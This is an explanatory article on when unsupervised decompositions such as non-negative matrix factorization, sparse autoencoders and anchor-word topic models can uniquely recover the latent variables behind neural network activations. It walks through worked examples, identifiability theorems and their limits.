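# When unsupervised decomposition recovers a neural network's internal variables

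## What it means to recover a network's internal variables

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Those numbers hold what the network has computed about the input so far, but a single number often corresponds to nothing a person could name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one unit of a small language model, producing one such number, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore look for components that are easier to interpret. One common approach is unsupervised decomposition, in which an algorithm splits the activations into components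 without any labels for the concepts it should find. The researchers then read the components as the variables the network uses.

That reading is safe only if the decomposition has a single solution and that solution is correct. Chemists, statisticians and computer scientists faced the same problem long before it came up for neural networks, and some of their mathematics applies here too.

### The linear model

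Suppose a layer has d units. One input gives a vector of d numbers, and N inputs, set side by side as columns, give a data matrix X with d rows and N columns. N can be very large: Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 units. A decomposition writes the matrix as a product,

X = AS,

where A has d rows and r columns, and S has r rows and N columns. Each column of A is a *direction*, a vector in the same space as the activations. Each column of S is the *code* of one input, a list of how strongly each direction is present in it. For a single input the equation reads x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sᵣaᵣ. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*, and r is its *width*.

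The equation describes *latent variables*, the true underlying quantities, when it is a hypothesis about where the activations came from, and *components* when it is the output of an algorithm. Interpretability researchers often call both "features", which makes it easy to assume that the two match.

The hypothesis rests on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Each active latent variable adds its own direction to the activations in proportion to its strength, and the contributions of several active variables add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, motivate the assumption with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Only the last step, from the variables to the activations, has to be linear. A latent variable can depend on the input in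 a very complicated way, and Elhage and colleagues expect that most do. Linearity also allows r to exceed d. If few variables are active at a time, a network can fit in more directions than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called *superposition*, and a dictionary with more directions than dimensions is called *overcomplete*.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Say an algorithm finds an A and an S whose product equals X exactly. Take any invertible r × r matrix B. Then

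(AB)(B⁻¹S) = A(BB⁻¹)S = AS = X,

so the dictionary AB with the codes B⁻¹S fits exactly as well. There are infinitely many such matrices, and linearity gives no reason to prefer one over another. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, conclude that the problem is worth posing only with further constraints on the factors, or with a penalty that ranks the solutions.

A small example shows how misleading the alternatives can be. Suppose two latent variables, "red" and "triangle", generate the activations of a layer with two units. Red adds (2, 0) per unit of strength and triangle adds (1, 1). Input 1 has the code (3, 1), so it is strongly red and faintly triangular, and its activations are 3·(2, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (7, 1). Input 2 has the code (2, 2) and the activations (6, 2). Let B be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which keeps the first direction and replaces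 the second with the sum of both.

| Factorization | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Code of input 1 | Code of input 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True variables | (2, 0) "red" | (1, 1) "triangle" | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Mixture | (2, 0) "red" | (3, 1) "red triangle" | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |

The mixture gives 2·(2, 0) + 1·(3, 1) = (7, 1) and 2·(3, 1) = (6, 2), exactly the same activations. A researcher who had only the mixture would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for triangles and that its "red" variable is zero on input 2, even though input 2 is quite red.

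A network's behaviour may not be enough to identify its internal variables. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying a word embedding by an invertible matrix M and applying M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately, but even then the latent variables need not line up with the units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that neither linearity nor superposition guarantees that a learned dictionary contains the intended concepts, and that low reconstruction error shows only that the codes reproduce the activations.

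### Constraints that narrow the choice

*Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) requires every entry of A and S to be zero or more, so components can add together but never cancel. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, ran it with 49 components on 13,232 photographs of faces, each a column of 10,201 pixel values, and the resulting directions showed parts of faces. Non-negativity rules out most choices of B, because they put a negative number somewhere in AB or B⁻¹S. It doesn't rule out all of them, since every entry in both rows of the table above is non-negative. A unique answer requires a further condition on the data, such as separability, which requires data points that involve only one latent variable. Network activations and directions can also have negative entries, so *semi-NMF*, which requires only the codes to be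 non-negative, is often a closer match.

*Topic models* apply the same product to text. X has a row for each word and a column for each document, a direction is a topic (a probability for every word), and a code gives the proportions in which a document mixes the topics. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, give the example of a newspaper article that is one half politics, one third sports and one sixth entertainment. Earlier theoretical work mostly relied on singular value decomposition, a standard factorization that allows negative entries, and could recover only the span of the topics (the topics up to an unknown B) unless each document had a single topic. The span is enough to measure how similar two documents are, but not to tell what the topics are about. Fu and colleagues show what leftover mixing looks like in a comparison on 1,683 news articles. They fitted latent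 Dirichlet allocation, a popular topic model, using a method with no known guarantee of uniqueness, and words about the 1998 White House scandal were scattered over several of its five topics. A method that guarantees uniqueness under mild conditions gathered those words into one topic. The comparison uses one corpus, and the reader judges by eye which topics are clean, but the scattered lists are hard to interpret as anything but mixtures.

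*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are a popular choice for language models. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active components of a wide dictionary. Its encoder computes a code z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder returns the reconstruction x̂ = Az + b. Apart from the constant b, this is the linear model again, with non-negative codes and directions of any sign. In the standard version, training minimizes

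‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over inputs. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error the training will accept for a sparser code. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions in this way, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reached 16 million on GPT-4 with a variant.

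The penalty uses the *L1* norm, the sum of the absolute values in the code. Researchers want to minimize *L0*, the number of nonzero entries, but doing so is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so they usually use L1 instead. The L1 penalty pushes every active component toward zero, so the code understates how strongly each one is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this effect as shrinkage. Gao and colleagues avoid it with a TopK SAE, whose encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then k by construction, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

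Incorrect codes can be sparser than the true ones. In the table, the true codes have four non-zero entries and the mixed codes have three. Their L1 norms, summed over both inputs, are 8 and 5 respectively. This comparison slightly favours the mixed codes, because a longer direction needs a smaller activation, and SAEs commonly fix each direction at length 1. With directions of that length, the norms are about 14.2 and 13.5, so the mixed codes still have the lower norm. This is possible because both inputs are at least as red as they are triangular. With a triangle that is not red, the mixture would need a negative activation, which a ReLU forbids. In larger dictionaries, how such conjunction components arise also depends on which variables occur together. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with a single active component,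 by giving each vector its own direction, but the result would have no structure.

### Identifiability, and three things it is not

Some of the freedom in B is harmless. Swapping the two components of the example changes only their order, and replacing (2, 0) with (4, 0) while halving the activations of "red" changes only the unit of measurement. Fu and colleagues define identifiability to allow both kinds of change. The model is *identifiable* under a given condition if, whenever the true factors A and S satisfy that condition, every best solution has the dictionary AΠD and the codes D⁻¹Π⁻¹S. Here Π is a permutation matrix (it reorders the components) and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal (it rescales them).

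"Best" here means best by a particular criterion, and Fu and colleagues stress that the same generating model can be identifiable under one criterion but not under another. The condition also concerns the true factors, which nobody sees. Fu and colleagues would prefer checkable conditions on X, but say that these are generally very hard to obtain. This is a serious gap for a trained network, because a theorem may apply without anyone being able to tell.

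Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the best solution. NMF is NP-hard in general, and so is fitting a topic model by maximum likelihood, as Arora and colleagues note, although separability allows them an efficient algorithm. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats an SAE as a fast approximate solver. Exact sparse coding would search for the best code for each input separately, while the SAE's encoder applies one fixed map to all inputs. According to a theorem in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an encoder of the usual form cannot recover all the correct codes, even when the data determine them uniquely up to sign.

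Definitions of identifiability usually assume infinite data. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) proposes a finite-sample version, which requires that some estimator achieve a given error with a given confidence at a given sample size. A network's rare variables may well fail this requirement even if they are identifiable with infinite data.

Finally, the model's assumptions can be false. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, use the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relation. Under the usual conditions, exactly one line fits best, and fitting with enough data will recover it every time, but that line is not the curve. Dorrell and colleagues count the truth of the assumptions as part of what an identifiability result requires. For networks, it is more useful to treat that as a separate question, because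 linearity and sparsity are themselves in doubt.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows why these distinctions matter. In its experiment, four kinds of SAE were trained with the correct width and L0 on synthetic 100-dimensional activations, built from 3,200 random directions with about 20 active per input. When every latent variable was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active components across a batch instead of the number for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some variables were common and most were rare, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

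The linear, sparse model was true here by construction, so false assumptions can't explain the poor recovery. Non-uniqueness is a poor explanation too. The true directions and codes would have reconstructed the activations perfectly, but these SAEs left around 30% of the variance unexplained, so they had not found the best decomposition the data allow. The training and the encoder are more likely causes. The experiment shows that an SAE can achieve a respectable reconstruction score while recovering almost none of the true directions.

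### What exactly gets recovered

Theorists also use "identifiable" for weaker results. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) includes a theorem that a classifier with enough capacity, trained to the optimum, represents the latent variables relevant to its task up to linear mixing. The theorem places no constraint on B, so it doesn't establish whether "red" is a component.

Recovering the true latent variables is also different from getting the same answer from every training run. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call the first *structural* identifiability and the second *statistical* identifiability. If every run recovers the true variables, up to order and scale, then the runs agree with each other, but runs can also agree on something false, as with the straight line. Researchers can test agreement on any network by training the decomposition again,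 but they can test recovery directly only where they know the true variables, which mostly means synthetic data. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs, which they call a bare minimum, one that SAEs often miss.

Recovering a variable's direction is also different from recovering *when* the variable is active. Suppose the correct dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation vector (2, 1) equals both 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) and 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1). Both codes are non-negative and have two active components, so the dictionary and L0 don't determine whether the second variable or the third was active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every direction can be matched in reconstruction accuracy by another encoder that activates different components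 on some inputs. Topic models have the same problem for a different reason. Arora and colleagues can recover the topics to any accuracy from enough documents, but not the mixture of topics in each document, because one document contains too few words to determine it. For interpretability, the codes matter at least as much as the directions, since researchers usually name a component by looking at the inputs that activate it.

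## Why non-negativity can leave only one factorization

The "red triangle" mixture had no negative entries, so non-negativity couldn't rule it out. On some other data sets, non-negativity rules out every alternative factorization. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) found a way to tell these cases apart by restating NMF as a geometry problem.

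### A cone between the data and the axes

Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, or per pixel for images. The points with no negative coordinates fill one corner of this space, the *non-negative orthant*. In two dimensions, this is the upper right quarter of the plane. Adding up r directions with non-negative weights reaches only a smaller region, a *cone* with its tip at the origin and the r directions as its edges.

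A data point has a non-negative code exactly when it lies inside the cone generated by the directions, and the directions have no negative entries exactly when that cone lies inside the non-negative orthant. An exact NMF is therefore a cone with r edges that contains the data and lies inside the orthant, and it is unique if there is only one such cone.

Without the outer limit, widening any cone that contains the data would give another one, so non-negative codes alone never settle the answer (which is why semi-NMF needs an extra criterion). The outer limit doesn't help either if the data stay away from it. Take the point (2, 1). On the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), its code is (2, 1). On the directions (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.25) its code is (1.5, 0.5), because

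1.5·(1.25, 0.25) + 0.5·(0.25, 1.25) = (2, 1).

Donoho and Stodden build such directions by adding a small number, here 0.25, to every coordinate of each axis direction. The resulting cone is narrower than the orthant but contains every point whose larger coordinate is at most five times the smaller one. For any finite data set without zeros, adding a small enough number gives a cone that contains all the data, and every smaller positive number gives another such cone.

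This argument applies only when there are as many components as dimensions, because it starts from the orthant itself, which has one edge per dimension. With fewer components, strictly positive data can have a unique factorization, although the factors must still contain zeros. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a 6 × 6 matrix with no zeros that has exactly one NMF with three components.

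### Donoho and Stodden's theorem

Donoho and Stodden's main result concerns images of an object with several parts, each of which can take several positions. Their data follow three rules:

1. *Generative model.* Every image is a sum of parts, with non-negative directions and weights. Each part has a separate direction for each position, so p parts with q positions give r = pq directions.
2. *Separability.* Every direction has an anchor, a pixel that it alone lights up.
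3. *Complete factorial sampling.* The data contain all qᵖ images, one for every combination of positions.

According to the theorem, under these rules only one cone with r edges contains the data and fits inside both the orthant and the subspace that the true directions span, so NMF would recover the parts. The anchors here are pixels, so no image has to show a part on its own, and in this kind of data none does.

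The proof works with the faces of the cone. A cone with r edges has r flat faces, and each face consists of the points that use every edge but one. The face for "left arm up" holds all the images in which the left arm is somewhere else, so the anchor pixel for "left arm up" is dark in all of them. Now suppose that another set of r non-negative directions reproduces the data too. Nothing can cancel, so any direction that helps to build an image with a dark pixel must itself be dark at that pixel. If the face holds r − 1 linearly independent images, building them takes at least r − 1 directions, which leaves at most one direction that can light the pixel. The same holds for every anchor pixel. Each of the new directions must then light exactly one anchor pixel, and within the subspace of the true directions this makes it a multiple of a true direction. (Donoho and Stodden phrase the argument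 in terms of dual cones, but the idea is the same.)

This proof has a gap because such data have fewer independent images than directions, as Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) show in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. Every part is always in exactly one position, so its position weights add up to the same total as those of every other part. With four parts and four positions, there are therefore at most 13 independent images for 16 directions, and at most 12 on each face, where the proof needs 15.

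The theorem is false for two positions. Pan and Doshi-Velez give a counterexample with two parts, which has four images and four directions, so each complete image can serve as its own direction. They therefore restate the theorem for three or more positions. Counting is enough to check the smallest such case, two parts with three positions each, which has nine images and six directions. If a factorization has no direction for part 1 in position 1 alone, each of the three images that contain part 1 in that position needs its own combined direction. Omitting one direction therefore adds three, and omitting any number of the six adds more directions than it removes. The theorem's conclusion holds in this case, but by a different argument from the published one.

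### The Swimmer test

Donoho and Stodden also tested the theory on data. Their Swimmer set has 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels, each showing a stick figure with a 12-pixel torso and four 6-pixel limbs. Each limb can take one of four positions, and the set includes all 4⁴ combinations. They ran NMF code published by Lee and Seung, who popularized the method. It recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of the 16 components also contained traces of the torso.

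The torso is in every image, but the 16 limb positions use all 16 directions. Each image also contains exactly one of the four left-arm positions, so adding the torso to all four left-arm directions makes it appear exactly once per image, without changing the codes or worsening the fit. The torso could instead be added to the four directions for a leg, or split so that 30% goes to the arm and 70% to the leg. Pan and Doshi-Velez show that every way of dividing the torso among the four limbs gives an exact factorization, so there are infinitely many, whereas the images without the torso have only one. Donoho and Stodden had called the torso a deviation "of small importance", which is fair for finding the limbs but not for uniqueness.

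A network could easily contain something similar. Suppose it has one latent variable for "day of the week" and seven for the individual days. If the general variable has the same strength whichever day is active, its direction can be merged into the seven specific ones in the same way without changing the activations.

The torso also shows that the matrix B from the linear model doesn't cover every kind of ambiguity. Pan and Doshi-Velez distinguish two kinds, which can occur in the same data set. In the first, the alternative dictionaries span the same subspace, and an invertible B always connects them. In the second, they span different subspaces, and no such B exists. The torso is an example of the second kind, since the dictionary changes while the codes stay the same. This can happen only if the rank of the data is lower than the number of components. Most of the later theorems assume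 that the rank equals the number of components, which rules out the torso problem but also limits the theorems to dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, so they don't apply to superposition.

### Sufficiently scattered codes

Requiring an anchor for every latent variable is a strong condition, and a weaker one can be enough for uniqueness. The reason can be drawn for three latent variables. If each code is rescaled so that its entries add up to 1, the codes lie in an equilateral triangle, with pure inputs at the corners. The codes are separable if there is a data point at every corner. The weaker condition requires only that the region enclosed by the codes contain the triangle's inscribed circle. Among all triangles around a given circle, the equilateral one has the smallest area, so no other triangle that fits inside the original can contain the circle.

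For r latent variables the circle becomes a round cone that touches every face of the orthant. In the notation of the linear model, the codes S are *sufficiently scattered* if

1. every vector x with x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1)·‖x‖ is a non-negative combination of the columns of S, and
2. no rotated or reflected copy of the orthant contains all the codes, except the orthant itself.

Part 2 excludes borderline cases, and its wording varies slightly between papers. Separability implies both parts. When we apply the same definition to A, each point is a row of A, which lists how strongly every direction involves one unit.

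The zero-free matrix of Laurberg and colleagues illustrates this. It has three latent variables and six inputs, one for each way of giving one variable strength 1, another strength α and the third 0, so there are no pure inputs. The directions follow the same pattern over six units. Laurberg and colleagues found that the factorization is unique for α = 0.1 and α = 0.3, but not for 0.5 or 0.7. This is because the circle reaches two thirds of the way along each variable's scale, and the largest entry of the rescaled code (1, α, 0) is 1/(1 + α), so the codes enclose the circle only if α is at most 0.5. At exactly 0.5 they touch it, and rotating the triangle by 180 degrees gives a second factorization, which is a borderline case of the kind that part 2 rules out.

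Fu and colleagues describe the central theorem, which Huang and co-workers proved in 2014. The NMF is unique if the codes and the directions are both sufficiently scattered, though this condition is not necessary for uniqueness.

Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, note that codes can meet the condition only if each latent variable is zero on at least r − 1 inputs, where r is the number of latent variables. Fu and colleagues report that when zeros are placed at random, codes with that many zeros per variable meet the condition with very high probability. A dictionary with thousands of directions and billions of inputs would easily have enough zeros. But a network's latent variables depend on one another, so the zeros in its codes are not randomly placed. If a combination of latent variables that the condition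 requires never occurs, adding more inputs does not help.

Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard. Gillis and Luce search for a vector longer than 1 whose entries sum to 1 and whose inner product with every code is non-negative, and the codes fail if one exists. They tested random codes with a fixed number of active variables per input, and more of these passed with 10r inputs than with 5r. With 5r inputs, some sets failed even when every input was pure, because some variable never appeared. A check took a few seconds on average with up to ten variables. The method can handle a few dozen variables and a few thousand inputs, which is far below the size of the dictionaries people train on language models.

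For small problems, it is useful to check the theorem's conditions exactly, because the theorem applies to any exact factorization, including one an algorithm has just found. If the factors meet the conditions, no other exact NMF of that size exists. If the true factors are also non-negative and the same in number, the algorithm has found them. The check partly addresses the worry that the conditions concern factors nobody can see. It doesn't help with an approximate fit, which is all an SAE provides.

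### What uniqueness can't do without

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives a simple necessary condition for a nonnegative factorization to be unique. No latent variable can be active on every input where another one is active, and the non-zero coordinates of one direction cannot include all the non-zero coordinates of another. If a factorization violates either part of this condition, other solutions exist.

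Suppose "animal", with direction a₁ and activations s₁, is active whenever "dog", with direction a₂ and activations s₂, is active. Then for a small enough ε,

a₁(s₁ − εs₂) + (a₂ + εa₁)s₂ = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂.

The left side is another non-negative factorization, in which some of "animal" has moved into the direction for "dog". Concepts are very often nested like this. If a network gives the general and the specific concept separate latent variables, plain NMF can't identify both.

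With two components the condition is both necessary and sufficient, but with three it is only necessary. Laurberg and colleagues give a counterexample, the 3 × 3 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. It has no nested columns or rows, yet it factors both as itself times the identity matrix and as the identity times itself. Krone and Kubjas (2019), in *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory*, derived a stronger necessary condition using rigidity theory, which studies whether a framework of bars and joints can flex. According to Gillis and Rajkó, no known condition is both necessary and sufficient for three or more components.

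In practice, the requirement on the directions is harder to meet. In the red-triangle example, red is (2, 0) and triangle is (1, 1), so triangle's non-zero coordinates include red's. Even with a pure input for each variable, (0, 2) could replace (1, 1), because (1, 1) is half of (2, 0) plus half of (0, 2). *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) states that codes are typically sparse enough to be sufficiently scattered, but directions in many applications are not. In hyperspectral imaging, for example, each direction is the spectrum of a material and rarely has zeros. Directions in a network's activation space probably don't have many exact zeros either.

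### Choosing the smallest cone

*Minimum-volume NMF* deals with dense directions by adding a criterion. Among all the cones that contain the data, it picks the tightest. With codes that add up to 1, the problem is to

minimize det(AᵀA) subject to X = AS and S ≥ 0.

The determinant is the square of a volume, and it grows as the directions get longer or spread further apart. For pure red and pure triangle inputs, the true directions (2, 0) and (1, 1) give a determinant of 4, and the alternative (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives 16. The criterion selects the true pair because its determinant is smaller.

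Craig proposed minimizing volume for remote sensing in 1994. A 2015 proof showed that if the codes are sufficiently scattered and the directions are linearly independent, the minimum-volume solution is the true one, up to order. The directions can be dense and can even have negative entries, so this is strictly a result about semi-NMF. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) instead spreads the codes out as far as possible. Without noise, the two methods are identifiable under the same condition.

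Codes that add up to 1 make sense for the proportions of materials in a pixel, but not for activations, because some inputs may contain more than others. Fu and colleagues describe a version that instead fixes each latent variable's total over all inputs. This loses no generality, because the scale of each variable is arbitrary. They compared four methods on noiseless synthetic data. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered codes for ten latent variables.

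| True directions | Separability-based | Plain NMF | Minimum volume, each code adds up to 1 | Minimum volume, variable totals fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-negative, 35% zeros | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Non-negative, no zeros | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gaussian, either sign | 0.73 | 0.26 | 1.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Plain NMF does well only when the directions contain zeros, as the theory predicts. The last method succeeds in every test, but it took about 9 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 for plain NMF, and its optimization problem is NP-hard in general. The test problems were also small and clean, and their codes had zeros in random places.

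Minimizing volume doesn't solve the problem of nested variables. If "dog" never appears without "animal", the codes can't be sufficiently scattered. When each variable's total activation is fixed, a wrong factorization even has a smaller volume than the correct one. Moving part of the "animal" direction into the "dog" direction lowers the total activation of "animal". Restoring that total requires scaling the "animal" codes up and the "animal" direction down, which reduces the volume.

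### What noise does to the guarantees

So far the product AS has matched the data exactly. For plain NMF, Laurberg and colleagues prove that a unique factorization is stable, meaning that small enough noise causes only small errors in the factors. How small the noise must be depends on its kind. They tested data made from all combinations of three pictures: a man, a dog and the sun. With random noise, the error in the recovered pictures grew slowly. They also simulated a failure of the additive model, in which a pixel where the man and the dog overlap counts once instead of twice. Past a certain strength of this effect, the error jumped, and the three components became the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself. If latent variables in a network interact instead of adding up, the decomposition could well fail in a similar way.

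*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) settled whether minimum-volume NMF is robust to noise when the codes are sufficiently scattered. It is not, because for any noise level above zero, some data set satisfies the condition and still has a minimum-volume solution far from the truth. The paper restores robustness by requiring the codes to be more spread out. The cone they generate must contain every non-negative x with x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ p‖x‖, which is the part of a larger round cone that lies inside the orthant. Setting p = 1 gives separability, and as p rises toward √(r − 1) the condition relaxes into the ordinary one.

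For any p below √(r − 1), Barbarino and colleagues bound the error in the directions by a constant times √ε, where ε is the largest error on any single input. The constant depends on p, on r and on how close the directions are to being linearly dependent. Near separability, the bound improves to a term proportional to ε plus a term for the remaining distance from separability. As p approaches √(r − 1), the largest noise level for which the theorem holds falls to zero.

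The theorem is an advance, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of components, r, grows. The tolerated noise contains a factor of r^(−9/2), which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a thousand components. Near separability, the factor is r^(−3/2), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. These are worst-case bounds, and recovery may tolerate far more noise on typical data. Still, an SAE that leaves a noticeable share of the variance unexplained has far more error than the theorem allows.

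### When only some components are unique

All of these theorems concern the whole factorization, so one ambiguous pair of variables makes uniqueness fail. Chemists have long asked which compounds in a reacting mixture they can identify reliably from their measurements when they can't identify all of them. Gillis and Rajkó turned this question into theorems about *partial identifiability*, the uniqueness of some directions or activations when others may be ambiguous. These results are probably more useful for a dictionary with thousands of components.

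The basic theorem applies to an exact NMF whose number of components, r, equals the rank of the data. It guarantees that a latent variable's direction is unique if the variable has a pure input and the other r − 1 directions remain linearly independent when restricted to the coordinates where that direction is zero.

In one example from Gillis and Rajkó, the directions are a₁ = (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), a₂ = (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and a₃ = (2, 1, 3, 2, 2), and each has a pure input. The pure input for a₁ is zero in the last two coordinates, so in any other factorization the directions that build it must also be zero there. The data have rank 2 on those two coordinates, so at least two of the three directions must be non-zero there. That leaves only one direction to build the pure input, so it must be a multiple of a₁. Neither a₂ nor a₃ has any zeros, so they fail the necessary condition and are not unique.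 In other cases, a component that passes the test can help certify others, and their algorithm repeats the test in this way.

Dense directions will rarely have the r − 1 zeros that this requires, but the two factors play symmetric roles, so the same theorem applies to activations. A latent variable's activations are unique if some unit responds only to that variable and the other variables' activations remain linearly independent on the inputs where its activation is zero. Sparse codes should often meet the second condition, but not necessarily the first.

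Deleting the fifth coordinate from the example removes the guarantee for a₁. The directions (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) then reproduce all three inputs, with the pure input (2, 1, 1, 0) equal to the sum of the first two. But every exact factorization close to the original contains a₁, so an algorithm that restarts near the original would keep returning a₁. It could find the alternative only by starting somewhere quite different.

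## What anchor words in topic models correspond to in a network

Separability is a stronger condition than sufficiently scattered codes. NMF is NP-hard in general, but when separability holds, a fast algorithm can find the correct factorization. The algorithm is easiest to follow in topic models, where separability has an intuitive meaning.

### Topic models as factorizations

A topic model ignores the order of the words in a document. To generate each word, it draws a topic from the document's mixture and then draws a word from that topic. The probability of a word is therefore a sum over topics, which *Optimal estimation of sparse topic models* (2020) gives as

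P(word | document) = Σₖ P(word | topic k) · P(topic k | document).

This is X = AS again, with the topics in A and the mixtures in S, and every column adds up to 1. Researchers observe only counts of the words drawn from X. A newspaper article of 300 words is far too short to estimate the probabilities of 15,000 different words, so the observed frequencies are a very poor approximation to X.

An *anchor word* has a non-zero probability in only one topic. Arora and colleagues give the example of "soccer" for the topic of sports. Most sports articles may never use the word, but any article that does is at least partly about sports. Separability requires an anchor word for every topic.

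### Recovering the topics

Arora and colleagues reduce the noise by counting pairs of words and averaging the counts over many documents. One document has too few pairs to be informative, but the averages become accurate because all documents share the same topics. The steps below follow the faster version in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012).

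1. *Build the co-occurrence matrix.* Entry (i, j) of Q is the probability that two words drawn from the same document are i and j. With enough documents, Q = ARAᵀ, where R holds the probability of each pair of topics behind the two words. Dividing each row by its sum gives the probabilities of the second word given the first.
2. *Find the extreme rows.* An anchor word can come from only one topic, so its row shows which words accompany that topic. The row of any other word is a weighted average of the anchor rows, and the weights are the probabilities that the word came from each topic. The anchor rows are therefore the corners of the region that contains all the rows. The algorithm takes the row farthest from the origin, then repeatedly adds the row farthest from the span of those it already has.
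3. *Write every other row as a mixture of the anchor rows*, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This is a convex problem, as *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) points out for a similar method, so there is no risk of getting stuck in a poor local solution.
4. *Read off the topics.* The weights are the probabilities of each topic given the word. Multiplying them by the word's overall frequency and rescaling gives the probability of the word given each topic (Bayes' rule).

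Consider two topics and three words. Sports uses "soccer" with probability 0.8 and "campaign" with probability 0.2. Politics uses "senate" with probability 0.4 and "campaign" with probability 0.6. Half of the documents are three quarters sports and one quarter politics, and the other half are the reverse. With enough documents, step 1 gives these rows:

| First word | Overall frequency | Second word "soccer" | "senate" | "campaign" |
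| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| soccer | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| senate | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| campaign | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.425 |

The algorithm picks "soccer" as the first anchor because its row is the farthest from the origin, and "senate" as the second because its row is the farthest from the span of the first. The row for "campaign" is one quarter of the "soccer" row plus three quarters of the "senate" row (0.25·0.50 + 0.75·0.30 = 0.35 for one entry), so a quarter of the uses of "campaign" come from sports. Sports therefore contributes 0.4 of the corpus through "soccer" and 0.25·0.4 = 0.1 through "campaign". Rescaled to add up to 1, these are the original sports probabilities, 0.8 for "soccer" and 0.2 for "campaign". The same calculation for politics gives 0.4 for "senate" and 0.6 for "campaign". The algorithm recovers both topics even though no document is about only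 one.

### What anchors do and don't rule out

The word counts alone can't show that anchor words exist. In the example, a model in which every document has one topic also fits exactly. Its topics are the two kinds of document, with probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for the three words, and neither topic has an anchor word. The guarantee therefore covers only separable factorizations. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (2025) state in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* that if the rank of the data equals the number of components, any two separable factorizations are the same up to order and scale. Factorizations that aren't separable may fit equally well.

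Several fields have met this problem under different names. Qi and van der Heijden (2025), in *A review of NMF, PLSA, LBA, EMA, and LCA*, compare NMF with four other models. Probabilistic latent semantic analysis is an early topic model. Latent class analysis explains a table of counts by hidden groups of people, latent budget analysis describes how people divide their time, and end-member analysis traces sediments to their sources. Unlike NMF, these models require certain rows, columns or whole matrices to add up to 1. Converting between the models only rescales rows and columns, so a second solution of one gives a second solution of the others. Qi and van der Heijden prove that each of the four has a unique solution exactly when NMF does, which means that uniqueness theorems for NMF apply to all of them. (For latent class analysis, this covers only tables with two variables.)

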